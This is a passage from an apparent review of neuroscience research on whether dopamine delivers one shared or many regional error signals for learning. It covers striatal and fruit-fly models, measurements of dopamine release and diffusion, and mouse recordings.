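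In their model, cortex and thalamus feed a striatum whose cells also connect to one another, and the striatum drives four output neurons. These outputs must reproduce four target curves, each 200 milliseconds long, over 5,000 presentations. The model has four dopamine neurons, one per output, and each fires above or below its resting rate in proportion to

εₖ = (yₖ − Tₖ) yₖ(1 − yₖ)

where yₖ is the activity of output k, Tₖ is its target, and the last two factors measure how responsive the output neuron is at that moment. A positive ε means that the output is too high.

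Each dopamine neuron releases dopamine from ten sites scattered at random through a cube of tissue. The concentration at striatal cell j is

Cⱼ = Σₖ εₖdⱼₖ, with dⱼₖ = Σᵥ (1/λ) exp(−|pⱼ − qₖᵥ|/λ)

Here pⱼ is the position of the cell, qₖᵥ is the position of release site v of dopamine neuron k, and λ is the distance over which the concentration falls to 37%. In the main simulations, λ is a tenth of the cube's side. The cells and release sites don't move, so every dⱼₖ is fixed.

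The synapses onto striatal cells follow a three-factor rule:

dwⱼᵢ/dt = ±α eⱼᵢCⱼ

Here the eligibility trace eⱼᵢ is a running average of hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)xᵢ. The sign depends on the cell type. Direct-pathway medium spiny neurons promote movement, indirect-pathway ones suppress it, and dopamine has opposite effects on the synapses of the two types. In the model, direct-pathway cells inhibit the output neurons and indirect-pathway cells excite them, so a cell's type determines the sign of its effect on the output.

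Exact learning would require the cell's outgoing weights, uₖⱼ, in place of dⱼₖ. The model relies on feedback alignment instead. The outgoing weights also change, by duₖⱼ/dt = −βεₖhⱼ, and gradually come to match the fixed diffusion pattern.

The mixture matters when, for example, one of two outputs is too high by 0.3 and the other is too low by 0.3.

| | Weight on neuron 1's dopamine | Weight on neuron 2's dopamine | Signal received |
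|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.18 |
| Cell B | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.12 |
| Every cell, uniform dopamine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With uniform dopamine, the two errors cancel and no striatal synapse changes, although both outputs are wrong. With mixed dopamine, cell A learns to fire more when output 1 is too high. The output rule then strengthens cell A's inhibition of output 1 in particular, so the cell comes to specialize in the error that contributes most to its dopamine signal.

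Wärnberg and Kumar ran each version of the network 25 times. With mixed dopamine, it learned faster than a network in which only the output connections could change. With uniform dopamine, it did no better than that reduced network, so plasticity in the striatum did not help. Shuffling the dⱼₖ values among cells, or replacing them with the exact outgoing weights, made little difference. The cells therefore needed different mixtures, but the particular spatial pattern did not matter. When Wärnberg and Kumar froze the output connections, alignment became impossible and plasticity in the striatum again did not help.

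### How far and how fast

The benefit depends on λ, which sets how far dopamine spreads. If dopamine hardly spreads, most cells receive none and the network behaves like the one without striatal plasticity. If it spreads through the whole cube, every cell receives the sum of all the errors, which is the uniform case. Learning is best at intermediate λ, where each cell receives its own combination of the four errors. A shorter λ can work if each dopamine neuron has more release sites. Measurements are needed to determine whether real dopamine spreads over a suitable distance.

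The speed of dopamine is a more serious difficulty. The basic model assumes that dopamine arrives instantly, but the target curves change over about 20 milliseconds. When Wärnberg and Kumar made the dopamine concentration lag behind the error, learning got worse once the lag exceeded the time scale of the task. With slow enough dopamine, the network did worse than with no striatal plasticity at all, because the signal was correcting the wrong moment.

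In the model, learning recovered when each synapse responded to changes in dopamine instead of its level. The synapse stores the concentration from a moment ago and subtracts a fixed fraction of it from the present one, which recovers the original fast signal. The paper acknowledges that this makes "arguably unfair use" of the model's perfectly regular decay. In tissue, the geometry around each release site and the reuptake of dopamine would make the decay irregular, and noise would limit what a synapse could recover.

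Diffusion can also help by carrying errors to neurons that would otherwise receive none. In *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment*, Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks of spiking neurons with e-prop, the trace-based rule that kept the simulated humanoid robot upright. Only 10% of the possible feedback connections existed, so most neurons received no error directly. In every one-millisecond step, part of the signal at each neuron decayed and the rest spread evenly over that neuron and its eight neighbors on a grid. Diffusion improved learning on all three tasks, with 20 runs per task. One task required the network to count cues and report the majority after a delay. However, the errors being diffused were still detailed and supervised, and backpropagation through time still performed better.

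### One error per region, or one per dimension

The failure of uniform dopamine need not contradict Artificial Dopamine, in which each layer learns from a single error, because the two models differ in both task and design. Wärnberg and Kumar's task is supervised, with a target for every output at every millisecond, and their model assumes that the midbrain already has the resulting error vector. No region in it predicts reward or computes an error from its own prediction. Each layer of Artificial Dopamine does both, and its hidden units also receive the activity of partner units, which the striatum model lacks.

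The uniform signal in this comparison was also unpromising because it was in effect a sum of four signed errors, which can cancel as in the table. The comparison did not include a single number that measured overall success, such as the broadcast in node perturbation. If a region had only one output, such as a prediction of value, the mixing would do little. Each cell's signal would be ε multiplied by a positive constant, so cells would differ in how strongly they learned but not in direction, and cell type would already supply the right sign. The result therefore applies mainly to regions that control movements in several dimensions.

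The most important assumption is that dopamine neurons have the error vector. Wärnberg and Kumar suggest some possible sources. The cortex or cerebellum might compute the error and send it to the midbrain, or a hierarchy of control loops might each set the target for the loop below. The error might also come from combining a TD error with random variation in movement. Suppose the brain commands a movement of (0.5, 0.5), the paw moves (0.6, 0.4), and the result is better than expected. Multiplying the positive TD error by the deviation, (+0.1, −0.1), gives a vector that points toward the better movement. This would require dopamine neurons to receive information about what the animal did as well as how well it turned out. *Correctness is its own reward*, a model of song learning in zebra finches, also arrives at a vector-valued error code. It cites evidence that stimulating two brain areas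 that may evaluate the song produces varied responses in the VTA.

Neighboring striatal cells in mice tend to be active together, and the model reproduces this. Close neighbors in the simulation reached a similar correlation of about 0.15, although the model's initial connections ignored position. This is weak support for the model, because neighbors that share inputs from the cortex would also be correlated, as Wärnberg and Kumar acknowledge.

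They propose a more decisive experiment: put two light-sensitive proteins with opposite effects into dopamine axons, then use patterned light of two colors to excite some release sites and inhibit others, leaving total release unchanged. If the striatum uses a vector-valued error, this should impair the learning of movements. Normal learning under these conditions would be strong evidence against the model, as would finding that neighboring cells always sense the same dopamine concentration.

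### Marking the cells for the chosen action

A single dopamine signal could still train the right cells if they were the only ones in a state to learn from it. In *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025) show why this condition is not met in the usual account of the striatum, and how a copy of the motor command could meet it.

On the usual account, choosing an action activates the direct-pathway cells that promote it and the indirect-pathway cells that suppress competing actions. A rise in dopamine strengthens active synapses onto direct-pathway cells, and a fall strengthens active synapses onto indirect-pathway cells. This works for reward, because the cells promoting the rewarded action were active and so respond more strongly next time. It fails for punishment. If the animal chooses action 2 and is punished, the active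 indirect-pathway cells are those that suppress action 1. Their inputs strengthen, so action 1 becomes less likely and the animal tends to repeat action 2.

Lindsey and colleagues propose that after the choice, a copy of the motor command excites both the direct-pathway cells that promote the chosen action and the indirect-pathway cells that suppress it. The table shows what happens to the indirect-pathway cells after action 2 is chosen and punished. The dopamine error is −1, the cortical input is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. For simplicity, the fall in dopamine affects only these cells.

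| | Activity of cells suppressing action 1 | Activity of cells suppressing action 2 | Weight changes | Next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account | 1 | 0 | +0.1 and 0 | Action 2 more likely |
| With a motor copy | 1 | 2 | +0.1 and +0.2 | Action 2 less likely |

The extra activity does not disturb the choice itself. An action's chance of selection depends on the difference between the activities of the cells promoting and suppressing it, y_D − y_I, and the motor copy adds equally to both. Learning, however, depends on their sum. If plasticity is proportional to the dopamine error δ,

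Δ(y_D − y_I) ∝ δ(y_D + y_I)

The circuit can therefore act on the difference and learn from the sum at the same time. In simulations where the only feedback was punishment for wrong choices, a model based on the usual account failed to learn a task with two cues and two actions, while the version with a motor copy learned it under every reward scheme tested. A more detailed simulation of firing rates learned a similar task in about ten trials.

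Dopamine in this model is a single global TD error. It can assign credit because the synapse's activity already contains information about which action the animal took, and the cell's type determines the sign of the update. Artificial Dopamine's updates also depend on the chosen action, and a motor copy could supply that information in a brain. The striatal model, however, has only one layer of learning synapses, from the cortex to the striatum. It determines which action's cells should learn, but does not explain how an error could train cells several layers away from the choice.

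Lindsey and colleagues tested the model on existing recordings of freely moving mice, whose behavior a computer had divided into short, repeated units such as turns. Across 48 sessions from ten mice, total direct-pathway activity correlated more strongly with later than with earlier total indirect-pathway activity. The model predicts this pattern if direct-pathway cells trigger an action and the copy of the motor command then excites both cell types.

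They also used images of 653 direct-pathway and 794 indirect-pathway cells. Just before an action, the direct-pathway cells associated with it were above their baseline activity and the indirect-pathway cells were below theirs. Once the action began, both groups were active. The pattern was the same in four mice in which they recorded both types together. The rise during the action is partly a result of the method, which selected cells whose activity increased then, so the opposite changes from baseline before the action are more informative.

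Other brain areas also drive behavior, so the striatum should learn about actions it did not choose. According to the model, this requires an error that depends on the predicted value of the action taken, as in Q-learning. A third test used dopamine recordings from 14 mice. A Q-learning model predicted transitions between units of behavior better than a state-value model or two models in which dopamine did not signal an error.

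These data fit the model's timing, but they do not establish what the cells do. Lindsey and colleagues linked cells to actions by their activity, not by their effects, so the indirect-pathway cells active during a turn may or may not be the ones that suppress turning. The model requires that they are. It also requires that the motor copy reach only the cells for the chosen action and that dopamine not alter the copy's own synapses, because learning would then spoil the targeting. No experiment has conclusively shown either condition. The model would fail if stimulating the indirect-pathway cells active during an action suppressed other actions but not that one. It would also count against the model if animals still learned normally from punishment when experimenters blocked the motor copy after each choice.

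### Compartments in the fruit fly

In the fruit fly, learning about odors depends on the mushroom body, a brain structure whose wiring and site of learning researchers know unusually well. Each odor activates a small set of neurons called Kenyon cells. These contact a few output neurons, which push the fly toward approach or avoidance. The output neurons' branches divide the structure into compartments, and each compartment has its own dopamine neurons. A separate error for each compartment would thus be a regional error that matches the anatomy.

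Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, modeled this circuit with 200 Kenyon cells, 20 output neurons and 20 dopamine neurons, one per compartment. Another 60 neurons stand for the pathways that carry feedback to the dopamine neurons. The synapse from Kenyon cell i to the output neuron of compartment j obeys

dwⱼᵢ/dt = D̄ⱼxᵢ − x̄ᵢDⱼ

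where xᵢ is the Kenyon cell's activity, Dⱼ is dopamine activity in the compartment, and the bars mark fading traces of each. If the odor comes first and dopamine follows, the synapse weakens. If dopamine comes first, it strengthens. The output neuron's own activity does not appear, which agrees with experiments on flies.

Jiang and Litwin-Kumar let training determine what the dopamine neurons signal. Over thousands of rounds of practice, they used gradient descent to tune all the other connections so that the network would learn well from this rule. This stage represents evolution and development. They then fixed those connections, so the network could learn about new odors only through its dopamine-dependent synapses.

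The networks could learn that an odor predicts reward or punishment, weaken that association when the outcome stopped coming, and pass it on to a second odor paired with the first (second-order conditioning). The last two abilities required feedback connections among the output, dopamine and feedback neurons. Networks without these connections learned simple associations when the researchers tuned them only for that task. When tuned on all the tasks together, they made errors on 42% of even the simple trials, while networks with feedback made none. Networks in other versions of the model formed long sequences of associations, reported whether an odor was new, or steered a simulated fly toward a rewarded odor.

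Among the dopamine neurons that emerged, one broad group responded to reward and another to punishment, and many also responded to odors that predicted them. Some fell below baseline when an expected outcome did not come, as a reward prediction error would, while others fired when an expected outcome of the opposite kind was omitted. The strongest pattern across the population resembled a reward prediction error, although perhaps few individual neurons carried a clean one. When the network also had to report new odors, the strongest pattern became a response to novelty.

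Unlike in Artificial Dopamine, no compartment computes an error from its own prediction alone, because the feedback neurons can combine information from all compartments. The tuning also solves part of the credit problem before learning starts. Whether a compartment should weaken its synapses after a reward depends on whether its output neuron favors approach or avoidance. In a layered network, the outgoing weight uⱼ provides this information. In the tuned networks, compartments with reward-responsive dopamine neurons tended to have output neurons that signaled avoidance, so reward weakened the tendency to avoid. Backpropagation, which had access to every connection, produced this match during tuning.

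Some simpler models of the circuit come closer to giving each compartment its own prediction error. In *Beyond prediction error*, a review of 25 years of such models, Webb (2024) describes several in which an output neuron feeds back to the dopamine neuron of its own compartment, so that the learning signal shrinks as the prediction improves. In the larval brain, feedback from output neurons is abundant and can supply more than half of a dopamine neuron's input, but much of it crosses between compartments. Webb also points out that flies failed to show blocking in experiments with combined odors, although a prediction error would normally produce it, and she warns that prediction-error theory may distort how researchers interpret the circuit. In the model in *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics*, output neurons for short-term memory instead send input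 to the dopamine neurons of long-term compartments, which follow a separate learning algorithm.

Two models built on FlyWire, a map of the neurons and synapses in an adult fly's brain, help show how finely the dopamine signal must be divided. Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, simulated all 139,248 neurons and averaged the activity of 12 punishment-related dopamine neurons into one number. Every synapse onto an output neuron for approach received that number, whatever its compartment. After 30 pairings of an odor with punishment, the approach neurons' response to it fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while their response to other odors changed little. When each synapse was given the activity of a randomly chosen Kenyon cell instead of its own, the effect almost vanished. The active Kenyon cells thus made the learning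 specific to the odor, without a separate signal for each compartment. However, Asis labeled the approach neurons beforehand and restricted the punishment signal to them. All five runs used the same simulated brain with different noise.

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tested the separation of reward and punishment dopamine. The model learned 60 odors in sequence, using either the real wiring from dopamine neurons to output neurons or a scrambled version that mixed the two kinds of dopamine. The wiring map does not include properties such as the excitability of cells, so Liu compared the wirings with settings tuned for the real wiring, with settings tuned separately for each wiring, and with settings limited to those consistent with other data. Keeping the two kinds of dopamine separate raised memory accuracy by 0.22, 0.40 and 0.22, respectively. By contrast, the advantage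 of the real wiring between Kenyon cells and output neurons reversed in the third comparison. The dopamine result supports at least two dopamine channels, but Liu did not test whether every compartment needs its own error signal.

In all these fly models, the odor synapses form a single learning layer, so assigning credit with a shared signal is much easier than in a deep network. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar's model also depends on its tuned feedback. It predicts that a reward prediction error should dominate the combined activity of the dopamine neurons even if individual neurons vary. Recordings across the compartments that showed no such pattern during reward learning would count against the model, as would second-order conditioning in flies that had lost the feedback to their dopamine neurons.

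## Measurements of dopamine release: how uniform the signal is within a region

The mammalian striatum lacks the visible anatomical borders that separate dopamine compartments in the fly's mushroom body, so only measurements can show whether every synapse in a region receives the same error signal. Guan and colleagues assumed that dopamine is uniform across a local area of the nucleus accumbens, but "local" could mean a few micrometers or a millimeter, and the evidence differs between these scales.

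A learning rule can tolerate some unevenness. Suppose that dopamine at position p in the tissue is

D(p, t) = g(p)δ(t) + ν(p, t)

where δ is the region's TD error, g(p) is a positive number that sets the strength of the signal at that spot, and ν is everything else that affects dopamine there. A three-factor rule multiplies dopamine by the learning rate, so a spot with twice the g just learns twice as fast. If ν varies at random and is unrelated to the activity of the synapse, it averages out over many trials, although it slows learning. The real problem arises when ν depends on the situation, for example when the same event raises dopamine in one place and lowers it in another. The synapses in those two places are then learning from different errors.

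### The case for an even signal

One reason to expect an even signal is that each dopamine axon reaches many cells. In the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Study finds systematic wave-like pattern of dopamine's signaling in reward-based learning* (2021), neuroscientist Arif Hamid says that a single mouse dopamine neuron contacts about 2 million cells, and compares the arrangement to a megaphone.

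Axons release dopamine from varicosities, small swellings along their length. According to *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*, only about one varicosity in four has the machinery for release. That still leaves roughly one release site for every 25 cubic micrometers of striatum, with sites spaced about 3 micrometers apart. Many dopamine receptors lie some distance from these sites, so dopamine has to diffuse to reach them. *Acetylcholine waves and dopamine release in the striatum* traces the idea of dopamine as a "global and spatially-uniform signal" to these facts about branching, density and distance.

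The uniformity of the signal also depends on whether dopamine neurons fire in synchrony. *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling* distinguishes slow background firing, at 0.2 to 10 impulses per second, from the faster bursts that many dopamine neurons fire together. A simple calculation shows how much a synchronous burst evens out the signal, assuming that every axon carries the same six impulses and that each site has a 6% chance of releasing dopamine on each impulse. *Computational modelling identifies key determinants of subregion-specific dopamine dynamics in the striatum*, by Ejdrup, Dreyer and colleagues, uses that probability to reproduce earlier measurements. In the table, variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

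| Side of cube | Release sites | Average number of releases | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 micrometers | 1 | 0.4 | 160% |
| 10 micrometers | 40 | 14 | 26% |
| 20 micrometers | 320 | 115 | 9% |
| 100 micrometers | 40,000 | 14,400 | 0.8% |

About two-thirds of individual sites release nothing during the burst, but cubes 100 micrometers wide all release almost exactly the same amount. The small-scale randomness is part of ν in the formula above. It would slow learning without biasing its direction, and diffusion between neighboring sites would reduce the randomness further.

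The calculation ignores differences between dopamine neurons' bursts, which add variation. It also ignores a finding from brain slices that sites release dopamine far more readily on the first impulse and then take tens of seconds to recover. If that also happens in living animals, release from a first burst would be more even than the table suggests, but release from a second burst soon afterward would be weaker, regardless of the size of the error.

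### Around a single release site

The closest view of release comes from Bulumulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Synapse-like specializations at dopamine release sites orchestrate efficient and precise neuromodulatory signaling*. They grew mouse dopamine neurons with neurons from the cortex or striatum on a film of sensors that brighten when dopamine binds. Electrical stimulation produced dopamine hotspots about 2.4 micrometers across. In slices from the dorsomedial striatum, a single electrical pulse produced hotspots about 2.1 micrometers across.

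In the cultures, an average of 34% of the varicosities in view released dopamine. The active ones lay against the branches or cell bodies of other neurons. Where a dopamine axon touched cells that did not express genes for dopamine receptors, it released no detectable dopamine. This suggests that dopamine axons release dopamine mainly at cells able to respond to it, rather than indiscriminately as in the broadcast picture.

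To see whether intact brains have the same arrangement, the team bred mice with a small tag on one of the two main types of dopamine receptor, either D1 (typical of direct-pathway medium spiny neurons) or D2 (typical of indirect-pathway ones). They expanded slices of the mice's brains to about four times their size to make finer detail visible, and found that both types of receptor form clusters. They then counted how often a cluster lay right beside a dopamine varicosity, and repeated the count after shifting the clusters at random in the image.

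| D1 receptors | Striatum | Amygdala | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varicosities beside a cluster | 24% | 58% | 34% |
| Clusters beside a varicosity | 17% | 9% | 43% |
| Contacts left after the random shift | 83% | 50% | 49% |

In the amygdala and the cortex, the random shift removed about half the contacts, so the axons and receptors seem to be matched. In the striatum it removed only 17%, so most contacts there are what one would expect from the density of axons and receptors alone. More than 80% of D1 clusters and 77% of D2 clusters in the striatum had no varicosity beside them, and dopamine can reach those receptors only by diffusing. Bulumulla and colleagues describe a hybrid system, with precise signaling at the contacts and wider spread when activity is high.

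In *Discrete spatiotemporal encoding of striatal dopamine transmission*, Yee, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied how neurons respond to dopamine. They combined two-photon imaging, a laser technique that can resolve parts of a single cell, with electrical recordings from indirect-pathway neurons. When they activated only a few release sites, dopamine stayed local and D2 receptors responded at separate spots along the cell's branches. How far the response spread and how long it lasted depended on which chemical pathway carried it inside the cell. Two synapses on the same neuron could therefore receive different amounts of dopamine, or respond differently to the same amount.

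This result does not refute the broadcast view, although Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Acts Locally, Not Globally* presented it that way. Activating a few sites resembles background firing, when neurons fire independently, more than the synchronous burst that follows an unexpected reward. The proposed domain-overlap model fits both sets of findings. In this model, each release affects receptors within about a micrometer during background firing, and these domains merge when many neurons fire together. A large positive error would then still reach nearly all the synapses in an area.

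There is some evidence of local patterns in behaving animals, though from the cortex. *Spatial pattern of dopamine release in the frontal cortex encodes reward prediction*, a conference poster from the University of Oxford, reports imaging a dopamine sensor in the frontal cortex of mice as they learned that one sound predicted a reward and another did not. Each image was divided into an 8 × 8 grid. In trained mice, the pattern across the grid predicted reward better than the average brightness did, and the squares differed more from one another as the mice learned. A control fluorescent marker that does not sense dopamine showed no such patterns. A learning rule with a single error for the whole field would not use this information. But the poster does not show that synapses use it, and dopamine axons are much sparser in the frontal cortex than in the striatum, so each square averages over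 fewer axons than it would in the striatum.

### A model of release and uptake

No current method can follow dopamine at every point in a block of living striatum, so Ejdrup and colleagues simulated it. Their model is a cube of tissue 100 micrometers wide, with about 40,000 release sites belonging to 150 neurons. In each small volume, the dopamine concentration C changes according to

∂C/∂t = release + Dₐ∇²C − VₘₐₓC/(Kₘ + C)

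The second term is diffusion, which moves dopamine from higher to lower concentrations at a rate set by Dₐ. The last term is uptake by transporter proteins on the axons. Vₘₐₓ is the maximum uptake rate, and Kₘ is the dopamine concentration at which uptake runs at half that rate.

The team simulated the dorsal and ventral striatum, changing only the number of release sites and the uptake capacity. The ventral striatum had 90% as many release sites and a third of the uptake capacity (2 micromolar per second instead of 6). With neurons firing independently at four impulses per second, dopamine in the dorsal striatum formed small islands with almost none in between. In the ventral striatum, nearly all of the tissue stayed above 10 nanomolar. This agrees with *Behavioral encoding across timescales by region-specific dopamine dynamics*, in which light sensors in freely exploring mice recorded a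 rapidly changing signal in the dorsal striatum and a slower one in the ventral striatum.

To see how far dopamine spreads during a burst, Ejdrup and colleagues simulated a higher firing rate at the 40 or so release sites inside a cube 10 micrometers wide. Three impulses at 10 per second hardly affected the surrounding tissue. With six impulses at 20 per second, dopamine exceeded 100 nanomolar in a volume of dorsal tissue ten times that of the source, or a cube about 22 micrometers wide. It spread further in the ventral striatum. A patch of dorsal striatum a few tens of micrometers wide could therefore, in principle, have its own dopamine signal, but only if its axons released dopamine while those around it did not. In the model, the 40 sites belong to dozens of neurons whose other branches run all through the cube.

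The model also calculates the fraction of receptors bound to dopamine. Half of D1 receptors are bound at about 1,000 nanomolar, a high concentration. Their occupancy rose about 50 milliseconds after a burst but barely responded to single releases, because dopamine from one site disperses within 1 to 5 milliseconds. This supports the idea that only coordinated release matters for direct-pathway cells. D2 receptors bind dopamine much more tightly, with half bound at about 7 nanomolar. At rest, around 65% were occupied in the dorsal striatum and 80% in the ventral, and after a burst occupancy took at least five seconds to return to its resting level. When every neuron stopped firing for a full second, D2 occupancy fell by only about 0.1.

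That last result is a problem for any theory in which dopamine delivers a signed error. In Lindsey and colleagues' model, for example, indirect-pathway cells learn from falls in dopamine. If even a pause that is longer and more complete than real ones hardly changes the state of these cells' receptors, the cells may receive little of the negative part of the error, however uniform the dopamine signal is. A reviewer of the paper concluded that pauses might be useless as prediction errors.

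One reviewer pointed out that Ejdrup and colleagues tested how tightly the receptors bind dopamine but not how quickly they bind and release it, which matters more for following rapid changes. The reviewer also objected that real bursts would activate sites scattered widely through the tissue instead of a compact cluster, and that real pauses would not silence every neuron at once. A partial pause should have an even smaller effect, though, so that objection does not undermine the finding that pauses matter little. Another reviewer questioned the receptors' properties, which the team had inferred from fluorescent sensors built from dopamine receptors. Two versions of one sensor, with the same binding site, differ almost fivefold in how tightly they bind dopamine (330 and 1,600 nanomolar). Ejdrup and colleagues replied with simulations across a tenfold range of D2 affinities. Pauses had little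 effect throughout, although the effect grew toward the weakest binding they tried, 20 nanomolar. They have published their code so that others can try different values.

The model also cannot show the brief peak of dopamine at a receptor cluster pressed against a release site, because its smallest volume is 1 micrometer wide. Bulumulla and colleagues found such clusters. In cultured neurons with D1 receptors, they also saw a chemical response to dopamine that lagged release by about four seconds and, on the outer branches, lined up with the hotspots. If such clusters drive learning, single releases could matter more than the simulation suggests.

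### Waves across the dorsal striatum

At a larger scale, the signal can vary in an organized way. Hamid, Frank and Moore imaged activity in dopamine axons across the dorsal striatum of mice (*Dopamine waves as a mechanism for spatiotemporal credit assignment*). When a reward arrived, the activity often swept across the tissue as a wave. The wave moved away from the brain's midline if the mouse had to work for the reward, and toward it if the reward came regardless of what the mouse did. Kim, Gibson and colleagues (2024) report that a wave takes about 200 milliseconds to cross the striatum (*Dopamine release plateau and outcome signals in dorsal striatum*).

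The delay by itself would make little difference to a three-factor rule. Suppose an eligibility trace fades to 37% of its strength in one second. A wave that starts on the inner side reaches the outer side 0.2 seconds later, when the traces there have faded to 82% of their strength when the wave began. Learning would be nearly a fifth weaker on whichever side the wave reached last, but every synapse would still change in the right direction.

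Hamid and colleagues propose a larger role for the waves. While mice were working toward a reward, dopamine built up gradually in one part of the striatum. The greater the buildup, the more the reward triggered a wave starting there, which in turn predicted what the mouse did next. When the mouse had no control over the reward, the buildup and the wave ran the other way and the mouse stopped working. In their model, the animal works out whether its own actions are producing the reward, and dopamine gives credit to the part of the striatum responsible for those actions.

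In the formula, g would then depend on the situation as well as the place. All the synapses would receive an error of the same sign, but those in the responsible area would learn faster from it. This kind of regional signal, which Artificial Dopamine lacks, would help to assign credit between parts of the striatum but not among the cells within one part. The imaging also shows only that waves are related to later behavior, not that synapses change more where a wave starts.

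The origin of the waves matters for where the brain computes the error. If individual axons spread so widely, midbrain firing alone would be unlikely to produce a pattern that moves smoothly across the striatum. *An action potential initiation mechanism in distal axons* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2022) describes a possible local source. Striatal neurons that release acetylcholine can trigger impulses in the far branches of dopamine axons, so dopamine release need not follow the firing of the midbrain cell bodies. A 2025 conference abstract, also titled *Acetylcholine waves and dopamine release in the striatum*, models how this could produce waves. In the model, the strength of the coupling between the acetylcholine neurons and the dopamine axons determines whether a wave of acetylcholine activity advances or recedes. The striatum might therefore reshape an error that the midbrain sent out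 as a single number, and recordings from midbrain neurons would not show the change.

### From one part of the striatum to another

The nucleus accumbens, where Guan and colleagues set their problem, has an inner core and an outer shell. In *Terminal Dopamine Release Kinetics in the Accumbens Core and Shell*, Saddoris (2016) measured dopamine in both regions of freely moving rats using voltammetry, which detects dopamine by the current it produces when it reacts at the surface of a fine electrode. After the same electrical stimulation of the VTA, release and reuptake were both slower in the shell than in the core. *Cocaine-Induced Changes in Tonic Dopamine Concentrations Measured Using Multiple-Cyclic Square Wave Voltammetry* describes a slice experiment in which uptake in the shell was about a third of that in the core. So even identical firing would produce a longer-lasting signal in the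 shell. Learning from a shared error can still work, because the difference mostly acts like a higher learning rate, but longer-lasting dopamine also has more time to reinforce whatever happens next.

Other differences are harder to treat as differences in strength. *Subthalamic nucleus exclusively evokes dopamine release in the tail of the striatum* reports that, in anesthetized rats, the resting level of dopamine was higher in the dorsolateral striatum than in the tail, at the back of the striatum, in all 35 comparisons. As the title indicates, activity in the subthalamic nucleus can also drive release in the tail alone, so the tail has at least one input that the rest of the striatum does not share.

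The broadest test in freely moving animals is *A unidirectional but not uniform striatal landscape of dopamine signaling* (2022), which measured release in six parts of the rat striatum. Pleasant events raised dopamine in all six, and unpleasant events lowered it. The size of the change, and how much it depended on the value of the event and the animal's state, varied from the inner side of the striatum to the outer. Cues that predicted these events came to have the same effect in every region. These results fit a shared error with a different g in each region, although signals that tracked prediction errors appeared only in the ventromedial striatum.

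Kim and colleagues found less agreement within the dorsal striatum alone. They implanted one optical probe in each of 67 mice, 36 near the center and toward the inner side and 31 nearer the outer side, to record light from a dopamine sensor. When sugar water arrived unpredictably, dopamine at the inner sites at first fell below its resting level and later rose only slightly. At the outer sites, small mixed responses soon grew into strong rises. If the early dip is real, the same reward would change synapses in two parts of the dorsal striatum in opposite directions, and no choice of g could turn that into one shared error. The rat study found nothing like this, but its animals moved freely, while the mice had their heads fixed. Each mouse had only one probe, so the comparison is between groups of animals, not between two sites in the same brain.

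Recordings like these cannot detect finer differences. *Distinct spatially organized striatum-wide acetylcholine dynamics* describes a recent design for covering the whole striatum, in which each fibre is 50 micrometers wide and collects light from a volume reaching about 100 micrometers beyond its tip and 25 micrometers to each side. At one release site per 25 cubic micrometers, that volume contains thousands of sites. Ejdrup and colleagues found that averaging over a large volume of their simulated dorsal striatum produced an apparently steady background level, although most of the tissue had almost no dopamine at any moment. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, which compared release in the striatum, amygdala and prefrontal cortex, acknowledges that differences within the striatum may be too fine for such measurements to resolve.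 A smooth recording is therefore weak evidence that individual synapses all receive the same signal.

The agreement among the six regions in rats is also compatible with each region having its own error, because a large surprise produces nearly the same error in every region, as in the three-layer example of Artificial Dopamine.

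## Recordings: whether different regions receive different prediction errors

Researchers can best tell regional errors from a single shared one at an event about which two regions would make different predictions. To see how their dopamine signals might then differ, write the signal in region or neuron i as

Dᵢ = gᵢ[rᵢ + γᵢVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)]

In the classic view, every quantity marked i is the same everywhere. In a real brain, any of them could vary, and the effect on learning would depend on which ones did.

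| What varies | Example | Possible use to a hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs behind V | One region uses only visual cues | The error comes from nearby predictions |
| The outcome r | Food in one region, water in another | Units that serve one outcome get its error |
| The discount factor γ | One region values distant rewards more | The region learns about a longer stretch of time |
| The scaling g | Good surprises count for more than bad ones | Mostly a change in learning speed |

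None of these supplies the outgoing weight uⱼ, which distinguishes one hidden unit's contribution to the error from another's. Evidence that dopamine signals differ is therefore not enough to show that they assign credit.

### Mice that solved one task in different ways

Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, found a case in which the full prediction of reward differs from a partial one. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse with its head held still earned a drop of water by turning a wheel to bring the pattern to the center. On some trials no pattern appeared, and the computer gave water at random half the time. The task stayed the same from the first day. Of 40 mice, 30 reached at least 70% correct, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials. An optical fiber and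 a fluorescent sensor recorded dopamine release every day in the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum.

Some mice learned what to do for both patterns, while others learned only one. A mouse that learned one might use only the right pattern, responding correctly when it appeared and making the opposite turn when it didn't. It could be just as accurate as mice that used both, because the correct answer was usually left when the right pattern was absent. The side a mouse preferred in the first days, before it used the patterns, predicted which pattern it would learn weeks later.

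Suppose a one-sided mouse has learned to expect a reward of 0.8 on both kinds of trial, then turns correctly and gets water worth 1.

| Trial | Full prediction | Prediction from the pattern alone | Error from full prediction | Error from pattern alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned pattern | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Ignored pattern | 0.8 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.0 |

The recordings matched the last column. Water caused only a small rise in dopamine after the learned pattern but a large one after the ignored pattern. Dopamine also rose when the learned pattern appeared but hardly responded to the ignored one. The difference remained on days when a mouse was equally accurate on both sides, so it didn't depend on how likely the mouse was to be right. Another six mice, which learned with more levels of contrast and reached 80 to 95% correct, showed the same result. Dopamine in this region therefore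 behaves like a prediction error, but the prediction leaves out whatever the mouse infers from a pattern's absence.

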